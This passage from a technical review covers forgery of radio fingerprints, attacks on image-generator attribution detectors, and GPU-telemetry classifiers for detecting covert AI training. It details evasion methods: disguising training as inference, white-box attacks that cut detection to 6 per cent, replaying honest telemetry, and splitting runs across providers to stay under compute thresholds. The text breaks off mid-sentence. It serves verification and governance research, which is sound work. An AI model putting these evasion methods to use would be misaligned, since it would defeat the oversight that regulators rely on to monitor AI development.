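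These success rates overstate how well the attacks worked, because the network had to attribute every signal to one of the four legitimate radios. The replay test also seems to have used the attacker's recordings without the distortion that retransmission adds. In a more informative test, the network could reject any signal when its confidence was below 95 per cent, but it rejected only 5 to 21 per cent of the attempts in which the attacker imitated the frame format.

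Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting*, gave the attacker an accomplice. The accomplice has a second receiver somewhere else, runs the same fingerprint check as the victim, and tells the attacker how close each forgery comes. This only helps if the fingerprint looks the same from both places, so the attack targets a feature designed to do that:

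$$C(\omega)=\log P(\omega)-\overline{\log P},$$

where $P(\omega)$ is the signal's power at frequency $\omega$ and the bar denotes the average over all frequencies. If the path to the receiver weakens every frequency equally, it lowers every $\log P(\omega)$ by the same amount, and the subtraction removes the effect.

The attack succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time in most of the simulated channels. Xu and colleagues tested it in simulation, not on real radios, using ten devices that differed only in I/Q imbalance and an attacker who knew the victim's classifier. Without a direct path, the success rate was 97.4 per cent in one simulated office, 0.2 per cent in another and 12.4 per cent in a channel typical of vehicles. The two low rates may be due to reflections, which weaken some frequencies more than others in a way the subtraction cannot correct. A receiver that relies on the same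 feature might also struggle to recognise honest devices in those channels.

The attack also failed when the receiver used raw samples, because these depend so much on location that the accomplice's feedback was useless. After results like those of Wang and colleagues, designers looked for features that stay the same from place to place, but these are also easier for a forger to study from elsewhere.

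Albousayri and Hamdaoui assumed an attacker with no access to the victim's receiver or classifier. They trained a neural network to estimate the eight numbers from overheard signals. Training did not require the true values, because the network only had to find estimates that reproduced the recording when put into the signal formula. The attacker could then apply the target's errors to any message.

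The test used 31 Bluetooth boards of the same model. With 12 devices enrolled, the victim's classifier mistook more than 97 per cent of the forgeries for the intended target. With all 31 enrolled, the rate was between 39.6 and 50.3 per cent, compared with 3.2 per cent for random guessing. This decline does little to help a defender, because the classifier also misidentifies more honest devices as the number enrolled grows.

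For those figures, the researchers fed the forgeries straight into the classifier. They also transmitted forgeries over a cable, at 1.5 metres with and without a metal sheet in the way, and at 7 metres. The forgeries' success rate fell steadily as the signal weakened. When the researchers corrected for the distortion from the attacker's radio, the rate rose by up to 20 per cent, close to its level without transmission.

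Older methods worked much better when the attacker knew the classifier. Albousayri and Hamdaoui tested Xu and colleagues' attack on the Bluetooth devices and found that it worked very well with full access to the victim's system but failed without the classifier. Another method adds small changes to a signal until the classifier gives the wrong answer. With full access, its success rate was about 63 per cent, but it corrupted 14.63 per cent of the bits, so the receiver could not read the message even when the impersonator passed the check.

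### Defences

Some defences change what the receiver measures. Albousayri and Hamdaoui found that their attack was least effective against classifiers that use the rate at which the signal's phase changes. That feature also gave the best accuracy on honest devices when conditions changed, so it appears to be an improvement with little downside, although the attack was not designed to defeat it.

Yang, Camtepe and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Security Enhancement of Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification in Time-Varying Channels*, built a feature from the transmitter's power amplifier, which distorts strong signals differently from weak ones. The device sends the same content $X$ twice in quick succession, at high and at low power. If the path has the same effect $H$ on both, dividing one received spectrum by the other cancels it:

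$$\frac{S_{\text{high}}}{S_{\text{low}}}=\frac{H\,F_{\text{high}}(X)}{H\,F_{\text{low}}(X)}=\frac{F_{\text{high}}(X)}{F_{\text{low}}(X)},$$

where $F_{\text{high}}$ and $F_{\text{low}}$ are the amplifier's distortions at the two power levels. Yang and colleagues used 20 legitimate devices and 5 rogue ones, all with the long-range, low-power LoRa radio technology. The receiver identified legitimate devices correctly 99.4 per cent of the time indoors, and 98.2 per cent outdoors at more than 100 metres with buildings in the way. The area under the ROC curve for spotting rogue devices was 0.992 indoors and 0.993 outdoors. But the rogue devices only claimed somebody else's identity and made no attempt to forge the fingerprint, so these figures do not show how the feature would fare against the attacks above.

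Even these simple rogues pushed the area below 0.9 when they sent their own signals under a legitimate device's name during enrolment. To detect this, Yang and colleagues trained two classifiers on the enrolment recordings, one from scratch and one pretrained on earlier recordings made in an echo-free chamber. The pretrained classifier is the more confident of the two when the enrolment is genuine, but the less confident when a rogue has contaminated it. This method detected over 90 per cent of contaminated enrolments with 200 recordings per device, but it needs clean earlier recordings of every legitimate device.

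Abanto-Leon and colleagues instead had the transmitter disguise its own fingerprint. In their system, RF-Veil, the device rotates the phase of each subcarrier by a random angle that changes with every frame. A receiver that shares a secret key can generate the same angles and subtract them to recover the true fingerprint. Ordinary receivers correct for phase shifts anyway, and the researchers measured no loss of throughput at distances of up to 20 metres.

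Their first version had a weakness that a PRNU forger would recognise, since it gives way to averaging. If the random angles are spread evenly around zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{jz}\big]=\mathbb{E}[\cos z]+j\,\mathbb{E}[\sin z]=\mathbb{E}[\cos z],$$

because the sine terms cancel. The average is a real number, which shrinks the signal but does not rotate it, so the true phase reappears. An eavesdropper needed about 2,000 frames, or a couple of seconds of traffic. Shifting the average angle on each subcarrier by a secret amount solved this. The eavesdropper's error then stayed at about 13 degrees however many frames they collected, while the researchers' own test for telling phones apart used a threshold of 4.5 degrees. RF-Veil also numbers its frames and rejects any number that is not higher than the last, which stops replays.

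RF-Veil in effect combines a passive signature with a planted one, and its protection against impersonators comes mostly from the planted one, which depends on a key. Someone who stole the key could recover the fingerprint and forge it as before.

### Physical origin and forgery

An impersonator does not need to copy a transmitter's chip to imitate its fingerprint. The receiver gets only a waveform and will accept any waveform with the right features, and a programmable radio can produce a slightly wrong frequency as easily as a correct one. The early claim may have seemed plausible because it would be very hard to manufacture a second chip with the same flaws. Those flaws explain why two devices differ, but how hard it is to imitate the difference depends on what the receiver measures and what equipment the impersonator has. An operator who replays recorded GPU telemetry also exploits the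 fact that a signal can be reproduced without its original source.

Radio fingerprints may be even easier to copy cleanly than camera fingerprints. A PRNU forger has to estimate a separate value for each of millions of pixels, and the triangle test detects the noise left in those estimates. A radio forger who needs only eight numbers can estimate them from many samples, which probably leaves much less noise to detect.

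In some of these experiments, the attackers had difficulty because they had to transmit from a different place, over a different path and with imperfect hardware of their own. Those obstacles protect a receiver only while the attacker has to reach it over the air. Replayed transients that failed over the air worked over a cable, and an AI operator who owns the building and its wiring would often be able to use a cable too.

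## Fingerprints of image generators and detectors with a secret key

Image generators also leave a signature in their pictures. It comes from the model rather than from flaws in a particular device, so every copy of the same weights leaves the same signature, whatever chip it runs on. Researchers use it for attribution, which means identifying the generator that made a picture. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026) links the growing demand for attribution to California's AI Transparency Act, which made the provenance of AI content a legal obligation. An auditor could also use the signature to check whether a provider still runs the model that passed the audit.

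### How a generator marks its pictures

One way to find the signature comes straight from camera forensics. Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018), in *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?*, studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to make pictures by trying to fool a second network that looks for fakes. They extracted each picture's noise residual $R_i$, as an examiner does for PRNU, and treated it as a fixed pattern $P$ plus random noise $\theta_i$:

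$$R_i = P + \theta_i,\qquad \hat P=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i .$$

With 512 pictures, the average settled into a stable, nearly periodic pattern. To attribute a new picture, an examiner correlates its residual with each generator's pattern and picks the best match. Unlike the PRNU formula, this method assumes that the generator adds the same pattern to every picture, however bright. Klier and Baier found that the noise in AI-generated images is not mainly additive, so a plain average probably misses part of the signature.

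The periodic part comes from how generators enlarge pictures. A GAN starts with a small grid of numbers and enlarges it in stages, computing the new values from their neighbours by the same rule everywhere, which leaves a faint repeating texture. A Fourier transform, which splits a picture into waves of different frequencies, shows this texture as sharp peaks. In *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models*, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022) averaged the residuals of 1,000 pictures per generator and saw strong peaks for every GAN they examined. Designers later changed the enlarging step to remove visible checkerboards, but Wesselkamp, Rieck and colleagues (2022) report in *Misleading Deep-Fake Detection with GAN Fingerprints* that the new step still left patterns in the frequencies.

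A neural network can also learn the signature without being told what to look for. In *Attributing Fake Images to GANs*, Yu, Davis and Fritz (2018) trained such a classifier on pictures of known origin. In *Attribution as Retrieval*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) look for the closest match among one to ten reference pictures per generator, so an examiner can add a new generator without retraining the network. Their network uses only the three lowest binary digits of each colour value, which contain little of the scene. But those digits cover a range of only 7 grey levels out of 255, and an attacker can change them without visibly altering the picture.

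### Attacks on public detectors

*Smudged Fingerprints* (Yao and Juarez, 2025) cites two earlier studies of attackers who adapt to the detector. In one, Goebel (2020) used access to a detector's internals to cut its accuracy from over 99 per cent to almost zero. The detector counts how often pairs of colour values occur together.

In the other study, by Wesselkamp and colleagues, the attacker knew nothing about the detector. They took 1,000 pictures from each of eight GANs (four designs, each trained on faces and on bedrooms) and altered them by about 8 grey levels on average. Deleting the highest frequencies made a neural network with 99 per cent accuracy mistake 90 to 100 per cent of the pictures for real photographs. Subtracting the average difference between the spectra of fake and real pictures never fooled that network, but it worked 74 to 100 per cent of the time against a detector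 that compares average spectra. The detectors relied on different parts of the signature, so an attacker who didn't know which one was in use could easily choose the wrong attack. Blurring, however, fooled the network on every face.

Yao and Juarez tested 14 attribution methods on 12 generators, all of which produce faces at 256 by 256 pixels. Six were GANs. Three were diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps, and three were variational autoencoders, which learn to compress pictures and rebuild them. The attacker had one of three levels of access:

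- With white-box access, the attacker can calculate which small pixel changes most reduce the detector's confidence in the right answer.
- An attacker who knows only the candidate generators can collect pictures from each, train a substitute classifier, attack that, and hope that the result also fools the real detector.
- An attacker who knows nothing can still compress, blur or resize the picture, or add noise.

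The changes were small, typically under 4.5 grey levels. The table gives results for five of the methods. The detector attributes an image to the wrong generator after a removal and to the attacker's chosen generator after a forgery.

| What the method examines | Accuracy without attack (%) | Removal, white-box (%) | Removal, substitute classifier (%) | Forgery, white-box (%) | Forgery, substitute classifier (%) |
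|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features learned by a neural network | 98.5 | 100 | 78.2 | 99.6 | 5.7 |
| Frequency statistics | 94.9 | 100 | 92.7 | 98.9 | 14.0 |
| Pairs of colour values | 91.0 | 97.5 | 84.8 | 51.6 | 11.3 |
| Denoising residual | 66.7 | 100 | 9.6 | 97.9 | 0.5 |
| Distance from real photographs | 63.8 | 91.4 | 2.3 | 16.4 | 0.0 |

The method borrowed from camera forensics, which uses the denoising residual, resisted attackers who had no access to the detector much better than most other methods did. But it identified only two thirds of the pictures before any attack, and it failed completely under white-box attack. Yao and Juarez found no method that was both accurate and robust at every level of attacker access.

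Forgery without the detector was much harder. If removal attacks scattered pictures at random among the 11 wrong generators, about 9 per cent would be attributed to any particular one, so most of the forgery rates in the last column are close to chance. The highest rate for any method was 25.5 per cent. The fingerprints of diffusion models and variational autoencoders tended to be harder to remove but easier to forge. The reverse was true for GANs.

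The removal rates for the substitute classifier are probably a little too high. Yao and Juarez tried six step sizes on each picture and counted a success if any of them worked, but an attacker who can't consult the detector wouldn't know which version to use. Even crude edits often worked, though. Shrinking a picture by 10 per cent and enlarging it again defeated one method 98.6 per cent of the time, and very light JPEG compression (quality 95) defeated it 48 per cent of the time.

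### Laundering a picture

Social platforms routinely compress and resize images, so an image can lose its signature without anyone trying to remove it. In the University of Edinburgh's *Deepfake detection techniques vulnerable to attack, study finds*, Yao warned that many fingerprint methods might fail as soon as someone shares or edits an image.

Someone who wants to hide a picture's origin can pass it through another model. Neves, Tolosana and colleagues (2019) used an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it, to remove GAN fingerprints from faces. *Dodging DeepFake Detection via Implicit Spatial-Domain Notch Filtering* (2020) reports results for a similar reconstruction step. Before reconstruction, a classifier traced 99.9 per cent of one GAN's pictures to the right source. Afterwards, it classified more than 99 per cent of them as real photographs, along with between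 79 and 97 per cent of the pictures from each of three other GANs.

Laundering can also make a real photograph look synthetic. Mandelli, Bestagini and Tubaro (2024), in *When Synthetic Traces Hide Real Content*, passed about 1,000 photographs of faces through the autoencoders of four versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. They skipped the steps in which the model changes the picture, so the copies looked almost identical to the originals. A detector trained to separate real from generated faces labelled most of the copies as generated. The process also severely weakened the traces that identify the camera model. Mandelli and colleagues warn that somebody could pass off photographs of real abuse as AI-generated, and investigators might then give them less attention.

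The copies still had a signature. Their frequency spectra looked like those of real photographs, except for peaks from the autoencoder's upsampling step, while pictures generated from a text prompt generally had a more spread-out spectrum. Mandelli and colleagues used this difference to build a two-stage detector. It first separates real photographs from everything that has passed through a generator, then separates laundered photographs from fully synthetic pictures. The detector held up against ordinary compression and resizing, but they did not test it against attempts to evade the second stage. Watermark removal can also leave a recognisable trace, so *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) counts a removal as successful only if the picture also keeps its quality and passes a forensic check.

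An unusual signature is most informative when honest people have no reason to process the file. They usually do have a reason to process pictures on social media, but an auditor could require a provider to hand over unprocessed outputs.

### Secret pixel positions

*AuthPrint* (Yao and Juarez, 2025) makes the detector depend on a secret key, to keep the detector from attackers without hiding how the method works. Yao and Juarez revised the scheme in 2026 and renamed it SPRINT.

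The verifier uses a standard cryptographic function to combine a master secret and a generator's name into a key for that generator. The key selects 32 positions in the picture. A 256 by 256 picture has 196,608 colour values, three per pixel, so there are about $10^{134}$ possible sets of 32.

Next, the verifier collects many pictures from the generator and trains a neural network, the reconstructor, to output the values at the secret positions. The reconstructor receives the whole picture, including those values, but compresses it to 512 numbers before predicting them, so it has to learn how the pixels in that generator's pictures depend on one another. These dependencies are slightly different in another generator's pictures, so the predictions are worse.

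The verifier trains one reconstructor for each generator. For a questioned picture $x$, generator $j$'s score is the average squared error at its secret positions $S_j$:

$$e_j(x)=\frac{1}{32}\sum_{i\in S_j}\big(\hat x_{j,i}-x_i\big)^2,$$

where $\hat x_{j,i}$ is the reconstructor's prediction for the value $x_i$. The generator with the lowest error is the named source. *Source Generator Attribution via Inversion* (2019) used a similar rule, in which the examiner tries to make every candidate generator reproduce the picture and chooses the one that comes closest. SPRINT needs the generators only to supply training pictures.

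SPRINT matched 99.17 per cent of pictures to the right generator on the same 12 generators as in the attack study. Yao and Juarez then tested it on six checkpoints (saved versions) of one GAN, StyleGAN2. The checkpoints differed only in the number of training photographs and in how the developers had varied them. SPRINT's accuracy was 98.83 per cent, while four of the seven public methods they compared scored below 65 per cent.

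The attackers knew how SPRINT works but not its key. They trained their own reconstructors on guessed positions, attacked those, and tested the resulting pictures on the real detector. These attacks removed the fingerprint from 0.54 per cent of the pictures from the 12 generators and forged a chosen fingerprint in 0.10 per cent. For the six checkpoints, the rates were 0.83 and 0.22 per cent. Attacks through a substitute classifier removed the fingerprint from about 1 per cent of pictures in both tests and forged one in less than 0.2 per cent. Resizing was the most successful simple edit, removing the fingerprint from 2.35 per cent of pictures in the checkpoint test. These attackers could change each value by twice as much as in the earlier study.

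A random guess has about a 0.5 per cent chance of including even one of the true positions, which helps explain why the attacks failed. Hiding part of an ordinary detector did not work nearly as well. Yao and Juarez showed the attacker only 32 of the 63 numbers that the frequency method in the table uses. White-box forgery fell from 99.8 to 14.9 per cent, but a substitute classifier still removed over 91 per cent of the fingerprints, and accuracy without any attack dropped from 93.6 to 77.1 per cent.

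### How the secret could be lost

The attack on SPRINT that Yao and Juarez call white-box is weaker than the one on the public methods, where the attacker had the actual detector. Their test of leaked positions is a fairer comparison. Removal succeeded 1.2 per cent of the time when the attacker knew 8 of the 32 secret positions, 16.4 per cent with 16, and 68.9 per cent with all 32. Forgery reached 36.9 per cent with all 32. Even then, the attackers had to train their own reconstructor, so someone who also stole the verifier's trained network might do better.

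A theft would probably reveal the positions for every generator, because one master secret generates them all. The verifier could recover by choosing a new secret and training new reconstructors, if it had kept genuine pictures or could obtain more.

Attackers might also learn the positions gradually by submitting pictures and watching the detector's answers. Yao and Juarez did not test this for SPRINT, since none of their attacks queried the real detector. In their 2025 design, the verifier answers only "authentic" or "not authentic", probably with a limit on the number of queries. They argued that recovering the secret was infeasible, partly because an attacker who found the right positions would still have to guess their order. The 2026 version sorts the positions, so an attacker who finds them also knows their order.

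Identifying 32 positions out of 196,608 takes about 445 bits of information, and a yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit. The attacker therefore needs at least 445 answers to recover the full set, and probably many more, because a small change at one position will often leave the verdict unchanged. But the leak test suggests that half of the set would already be useful, and an attacker might also search for a picture that passes without learning any positions. The query limit is therefore important, and it has to apply to everyone, because a provider could pose as an ordinary user of the checking service.

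### Checking which model a provider runs

AuthPrint's original purpose was to catch a provider that passes an audit and then swaps in a cheaper model. The 2026 version tests this with the six StyleGAN2 checkpoints. For each checkpoint, the verifier trains a reconstructor and sets a threshold using only that checkpoint's pictures, then has to reject pictures from the other five. Kimpson's signature check on GPU current works similarly.

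The mean area under the ROC curve was 0.993. The detector caught 96.6 per cent of the substitutes' pictures at a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of genuine pictures, and 97.8 per cent at a threshold that flagged 5 per cent. Most misses came from a few difficult pairs, especially checkpoints with the same type of training that differed mainly in whether they had learned from 30,000 or 70,000 photographs.

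An auditor can combine the evidence from many pictures. Suppose it tests 1,000 at the 1 per cent false-alarm rate, and that errors on different pictures are independent. The test would flag about 10 pictures from an honest provider, give or take 3. It would flag about 966 from a provider that had replaced the model completely, and about 20 from one that used the substitute for 1 request in 100. The auditor would need more pictures for the difficult pairs.

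These figures apply to a provider that swaps the model without disguising the result, because Yao and Juarez did not attack the detector in this experiment. Their other tests suggest that a disguise would be difficult without the key, but in those tests a picture had to match one generator better than the rest, whereas here its error only has to fall below a fixed value. They also assume that a substitute must be cheaper to run than the genuine model, since the provider wants to save money. That assumption would not apply to a provider that wanted to serve a model with capabilities the auditor had forbidden.

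The verifier also has to know that it is enrolling the right model. Yao and Juarez assume that the provider shows the genuine model during certification, when contracts and legal penalties discourage cheating. A provider that showed a different model would contaminate the reference, as a rogue radio can during enrolment. The detector needs only the finished pictures, so the verifier can run it on its own computers and avoid part of the dispute over showing a detector to the party it checks.

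Yao and Juarez tested SPRINT only on generators of 256-by-256-pixel face images. The method also needs a separate reconstructor for each model, so it suits an auditor with a known list of models better than an investigator with an image from an unknown source.

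## GPU telemetry read from the operator's own chips

NVIDIA's GPUs contain sensors and counters that software can read through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML). A verifier could use these readings to look for hidden training without slowing the chip down or exposing the model's weights or training data. Rahman and Tajdari tested how well this works when somebody tries to hide the training. They recorded nine values once a second: how busy the processor and the memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction between the GPU and its host computer.

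Profiling tools give much more detail, but they slow workloads far too much for continuous monitoring. Rahman and Tajdari mention one system that identifies inference workloads by profiling them and slows them by a factor of 13 to 54.

### Telling training from other work

Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200 data-centre chip. They report 162 distinct workloads, although their breakdowns by type add up to 149 in one place and 152 in another. Of the runs, 867 were training (421 of them disguised), 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and physics simulation. The recordings total about 117 GPU-hours, an average of five minutes per run, whereas a large training run lasts weeks.

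A simple rule based on the type of arithmetic would not be enough to identify training, because some kinds of inference also do many calculations for each byte fetched from memory. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations that involved no training, and 101 of them fell within the range typical of training. They therefore looked at how the readings change over time. From each window of 5 to 60 seconds they computed 166 numbers, including averages, the spread of each reading, and how well the power draw at one moment predicts the draw a few seconds later. Reading the counters once a second cannot resolve any rhythm that repeats more often than every two seconds, and many training steps are shorter than that.

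The classifier is a random forest of 400 decision trees that vote on the answer. It first decides whether the work is AI and then whether it is training or inference. The second stage ignores absolute levels of power and memory, so a cheater cannot disguise training as inference just by matching the average power draw of an inference chip.

With 30-second windows, the classifier was 98.2 per cent accurate, detecting 98.9 per cent of training with a false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was at least 99.4 per cent accurate. But classifiers trained on a single consumer GPU often scored below 50 per cent on data-centre chips, so a regulator would need recordings from a range of hardware.

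The 98.2 per cent figure covers nearly all the runs, including the disguised ones, but the classifier had usually trained on other runs that used the same disguise, so the figure does not show how well it would detect unfamiliar ones. The false-alarm rate would also be a problem in practice. Most runs in the experiment were training, so most flags were correct, but if only 1 per cent of a data centre's windows contained hidden training, about three in four flags would be false.

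### Five rounds of monitor against evader

Rahman and Tajdari then repeatedly designed new disguises to exploit the classifier's weaknesses and retrained it on the results. After five rounds, they had 20 families of disguise.

The table gives detection rates, with ranges across the disguise families in each round. The baseline classifier was trained only on undisguised work. The last column gives rates for a classifier retrained on other disguises but not on the family under test. Once the classifier had been trained on a family, it detected that family 100 per cent of the time in every round.

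| Round | What the evader did | Baseline classifier (%) | Previous round's classifier (%) | Retrained, family not seen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changed how busy the GPU looked | 6–96 | – | 59–100 |
| 2 | Used less memory or imitated non-AI work | 0–91 | 20–95 | 80–100 |
| 3 | Mixed training into inference | 52–60 | 48–57 | 87–100 |
| 4, one GPU | Combined earlier disguises | 19–100 | 83–100 | 98–100 |
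| 4, several GPUs | Spread disguised training across chips | 72–100 | 71–100 | 100 |
| 5 | Studied the classifier's internals | – | 6–100 | 43–87 |

In the early rounds, the defence consisted almost entirely of retraining the classifier. After round 3, Rahman and Tajdari added two measures, total energy used and the correlation between power and memory, because diluted training still uses extra energy. After round 5, they added measures of how memory use settles at the start of a job. They also collected more examples of honest inference with large models, presumably to stop the classifier from mistaking such inference for training.

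The lowest detection rate by the previous round's classifier rose from 20 per cent in round 2 to 48 per cent in round 3 and 83 per cent for single GPUs in round 4. The rate fell to 6 per cent once the evader could inspect the monitor's internals, reversing the monitor's apparent gains.

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the cost of the remaining disguises makes them unviable at the frontier, but they did not measure how much each one slowed training. The cost also depends on what else the operator does with the chips. In round 3, the evader mixed each batch of training with up to 20 batches of inference. A training batch costs about as much as three inference batches of the same size, so at the highest dilution about 13 per cent of the computation was training:

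$$\frac{3}{3+20}\approx 0.13.$$

An operator running decoy inference wastes 87 per cent of its computation, which few companies would accept, but one with real customers would have to run the inference anyway. With 100,000 GPUs, the remaining 13 per cent is enough to reach $10^{26}$ operations in about six months. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines whether the extra energy would still expose such an operator.

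### Testing on an unfamiliar disguise

The last column of the table comes from leave-one-strategy-out testing. If $D_j$ is the detection rate on family $j$ when the classifier has not seen it, there are two obvious ways to summarise the results:

$$\bar D=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20}D_j = 92.2\%,\qquad \min_j D_j = 42.6\%.$$

Without the two white-box families, the average accuracy on unseen disguises is 95.2 per cent and the minimum is 59.1 per cent. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, give the average for unseen disguises as 98.2 per cent, but that is the accuracy across the whole collection. The minimum matters more to a verifier who faces an adaptive adversary.

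The method also depends on how different the families are from one another. The classifier caught at least 99.6 per cent of each of the four multi-GPU families when it had not seen that family, but they come in two similar pairs, so a close relative always remained in the training data. The baseline figures are better evidence for Rahman and Tajdari's view that coordinated training is harder to hide, because a classifier that had never seen any disguise still caught 72 to 100 per cent of the multi-GPU runs. They attribute this partly to traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. None of the nine counters measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier probably detected it indirectly, through its effect on power and utilisation.

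The multi-GPU result matters most for large training runs, which need thousands of chips, but the experiments used at most eight GPUs in one server. The multi-GPU disguises also all date from round 4, before the evader could examine the classifier, so the strongest attack was never tested against the strongest defence.

The lowest detection rate, 42.6 per cent of windows, was for diluted LoRA, in which the operator surrounds LoRA updates with inference. At that rate, the classifier would flag about 1,200 of the 2,880 half-minute windows in a day, compared with about 90 for honest work. A verifier might therefore still catch a long run, provided the classifier flags some windows of every run. If it always catches some versions of the disguise and always misses others, watching for longer adds nothing. The family had only three versions, too few to show which is the case.

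### A stolen detector or a shared one

Rahman and Tajdari treat white-box access as a disaster scenario. This makes sense for a national regulator or a cloud company, since neither has to show its monitor to the people it checks. Either can rely partly on secrecy and retrain the monitor if it is stolen.

The 43 to 87 per cent range measures how well that remedy works. The evader tuned its disguises against the round 4 classifier, and Rahman and Tajdari then tested them on a retrained version that had not been trained on that family. The range therefore applies when a regulator has replaced a defeated detector and the evader cannot inspect the new one.

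Rival states, by contrast, would each insist on inspecting the detector. Proposals for verification between states already assume this openness. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) has a section on the mutual verification of hardware and code. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman works, describes a device for recording a data centre's network traffic whose design all parties would know. If the same condition applies to a telemetry classifier, the operator has white-box access from the start, without needing to steal anything.

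The 6 per cent figure applies in that case, because the evader always has the detector currently in use. Retraining doesn't solve the problem, since the other side would have to inspect the new version too and could then look for its weaknesses. In Rahman and Tajdari's contest the defender has the advantage of retraining last, but under a treaty the cheater has the last move. They leave open whether further white-box rounds would make the classifier more resistant or whether an evader with full access can always win.

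A secret detector is therefore a poor plan for a treaty, though a reasonable one for a cloud company. States could still agree on a public design with a secret part that the verifier chooses after the inspection. The secret part could be the measurement schedule, which would force the operator to keep up the disguise all the time. But this is no better than continuous monitoring and does not make the disguise any easier to spot. It could also be the key to a detector like the one Yao and Juarez built for images, although merely hiding some of an ordinary detector's features did little to prevent removal in their tests.

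Rahman and Tajdari have released their classifier and invited others to try to defeat it. This is a good way to find its weaknesses, but a regulator who used the released version would face white-box attacks from the first day. Even if the regulator retrained it privately, an evader could follow the published method to build a substitute and practise on that.

### A verifier that has seen only one kind of work

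A one-class verifier learns from a single kind of work and judges everything else by how far it is from those examples. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, trained such a verifier on power telemetry from a single GPU, using only training runs of Llama, a family of language models. Training runs of Qwen, a different family, were close to the Llama examples. Inference and the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier, were much further away. The training of BERT, an older type of language model that learns by filling in missing words, was near the verifier's decision boundary.

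The result suggests that large language models share a pattern of power use during training across model families. If an operator declares that a chip is training a language model, the verifier can check the chip's power readings against this pattern, and a cheater would have to imitate it.

The method is weaker at finding training that an operator has not declared. The verifier would flag readings close to its examples of training, so any disguise that moved the readings far enough away would succeed, whatever they ended up resembling. Kimpson's signature check avoids this by learning from the permitted work. The study's workloads include no disguised training, so it does not show how far a cheater could move the readings or at what cost.

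### Estimating the size of a run

Most rules on AI training depend on the amount of computation, so a verifier may also need to know how large a run was. *flop around and find out llm training workload size* reports an attempt to estimate this from telemetry on two NVIDIA V100s, an older data-centre GPU. The method starts with the energy the chips used above their idle level and subtracts what went into other things:

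$$\text{operations}\approx\frac{E-c_m M-c_n N-P_0 t}{c_f}.$$

Here $E$ is the energy, $M$ is the data moved to and from memory, $N$ is the data moved between the two GPUs, $P_0$ is a fixed power overhead and $t$ is the length of the run. The constants $c_m$, $c_n$ and $c_f$ are the energy used to move a unit of data to or from memory, to move a unit between the GPUs, and to do one operation. The researcher fitted the constants to known training runs.

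The estimates had a median error of 15.1 per cent on configurations not used in the fitting. Estimates from power alone were slightly better, at 12.9 per cent, and a small neural network reduced the error to 10.4 per cent. When the researcher designed training runs to mislead the estimator, the median error rose to about 25 per cent. In the worst case, the estimate was 41 per cent too low, so a run at about 1.7 times a legal threshold would appear to be just under it. This was one person's attempt to fool their own estimator, so someone with more time might do better.

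### Splitting a run across providers

A developer can also stay under a threshold by dividing the work. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a large bank transfer so that no part triggers a report. The developer might train in stages, moving the partly trained model from one cloud account to another, or train on several accounts at once and combine the updates at intervals. It can also disguise each piece as something other than training.

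Seferis and Fist propose that cloud companies identify their customers, record the size of each job and report large ones to a central body. That body would add up jobs that could be parts of one larger job, either because one customer ran them in succession or because they exchanged large amounts of data while running in parallel. It would flag any customer whose combined total or rate of computation was too high. The rate limit would be low enough that a frontier model would take at least three or four years to train. A model that needs $10^{26}$ operations would take three years to train on about 2,000 data-centre GPUs running continuously.

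The central body can only add up the jobs that the cloud companies report as possible training. Suppose that a run needs $T$ operations and that the companies recognise a fraction $d$ of the work as training. The recognised total is $dT$, which reaches a threshold $C$ only when

$$T=\frac{C}{d}.$$

If the companies recognise 99 per cent of the work, the developer gains almost nothing by splitting it. At the 42.6 per cent that Rahman and Tajdari measured for diluted LoRA, a developer could run $2.3\times10^{26}$ operations before the recognised part reached $10^{26}$. At 6 per cent, it could run $1.7\times10^{27}$. The real margin would be smaller, since a company that found one disguised job would probably investigate the customer's others. But the calculation shows why Rahman and Tajdari say that the defence against structuring collapses if a tenant can fool its host.

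Seferis and Fist rely less on recognising training by its pattern. Their rule flags a job as possible training if its total computation, its speed or the bandwidth between its servers exceeds a limit, whatever its activity pattern. They argue that a disguise can add activity but cannot reduce these quantities below what the training needs. The drawback is that many honest customers would also exceed a limit. Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of $10^{24}$ operations for total computation, which 1,000 busy GPUs can reach in about 23 days, so any large inference service would need an inspection. A telemetry classifier could clear most of those customers, but then a cheater would only have to fool the classifier.

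Seferis and Fist identify training on separate clusters that hardly need to communicate as one case in which their approach fails. At the time, experiments had cut communication about 500-fold, but only for small models on four servers of eight GPUs each. In a companion paper, summarised by MIRI, Rahman simulated larger runs and found that a developer could pass $10^{26}$ operations with under $4 billion of hardware in nodes too small to trigger monitoring. Rahman expects this cost to be unattractive but not prohibitive. A better classifier would not help, because nobody would be reading those nodes' telemetry. Rahman recommends tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and limiting unregistered hardware.

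### Invented and replayed readings

Rahman and Tajdari's detection rates all assume that the readings are real. This is reasonable when a cloud company monitors its tenants, but an operator that owns the machines can forge or replay the telemetry. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that no improvement to the classifier can detect this. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, add that anyone with enough control over the host computer can reset or suppress the counters, and that even high-end chips such as NVIDIA's H100 keep no sealed log.

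The effect of a replay on the detection rate follows directly from the definitions. If $x'$ is a recording of honest work that the operator sends during hidden training, the classifier gives it the score it would give any other honest recording. So

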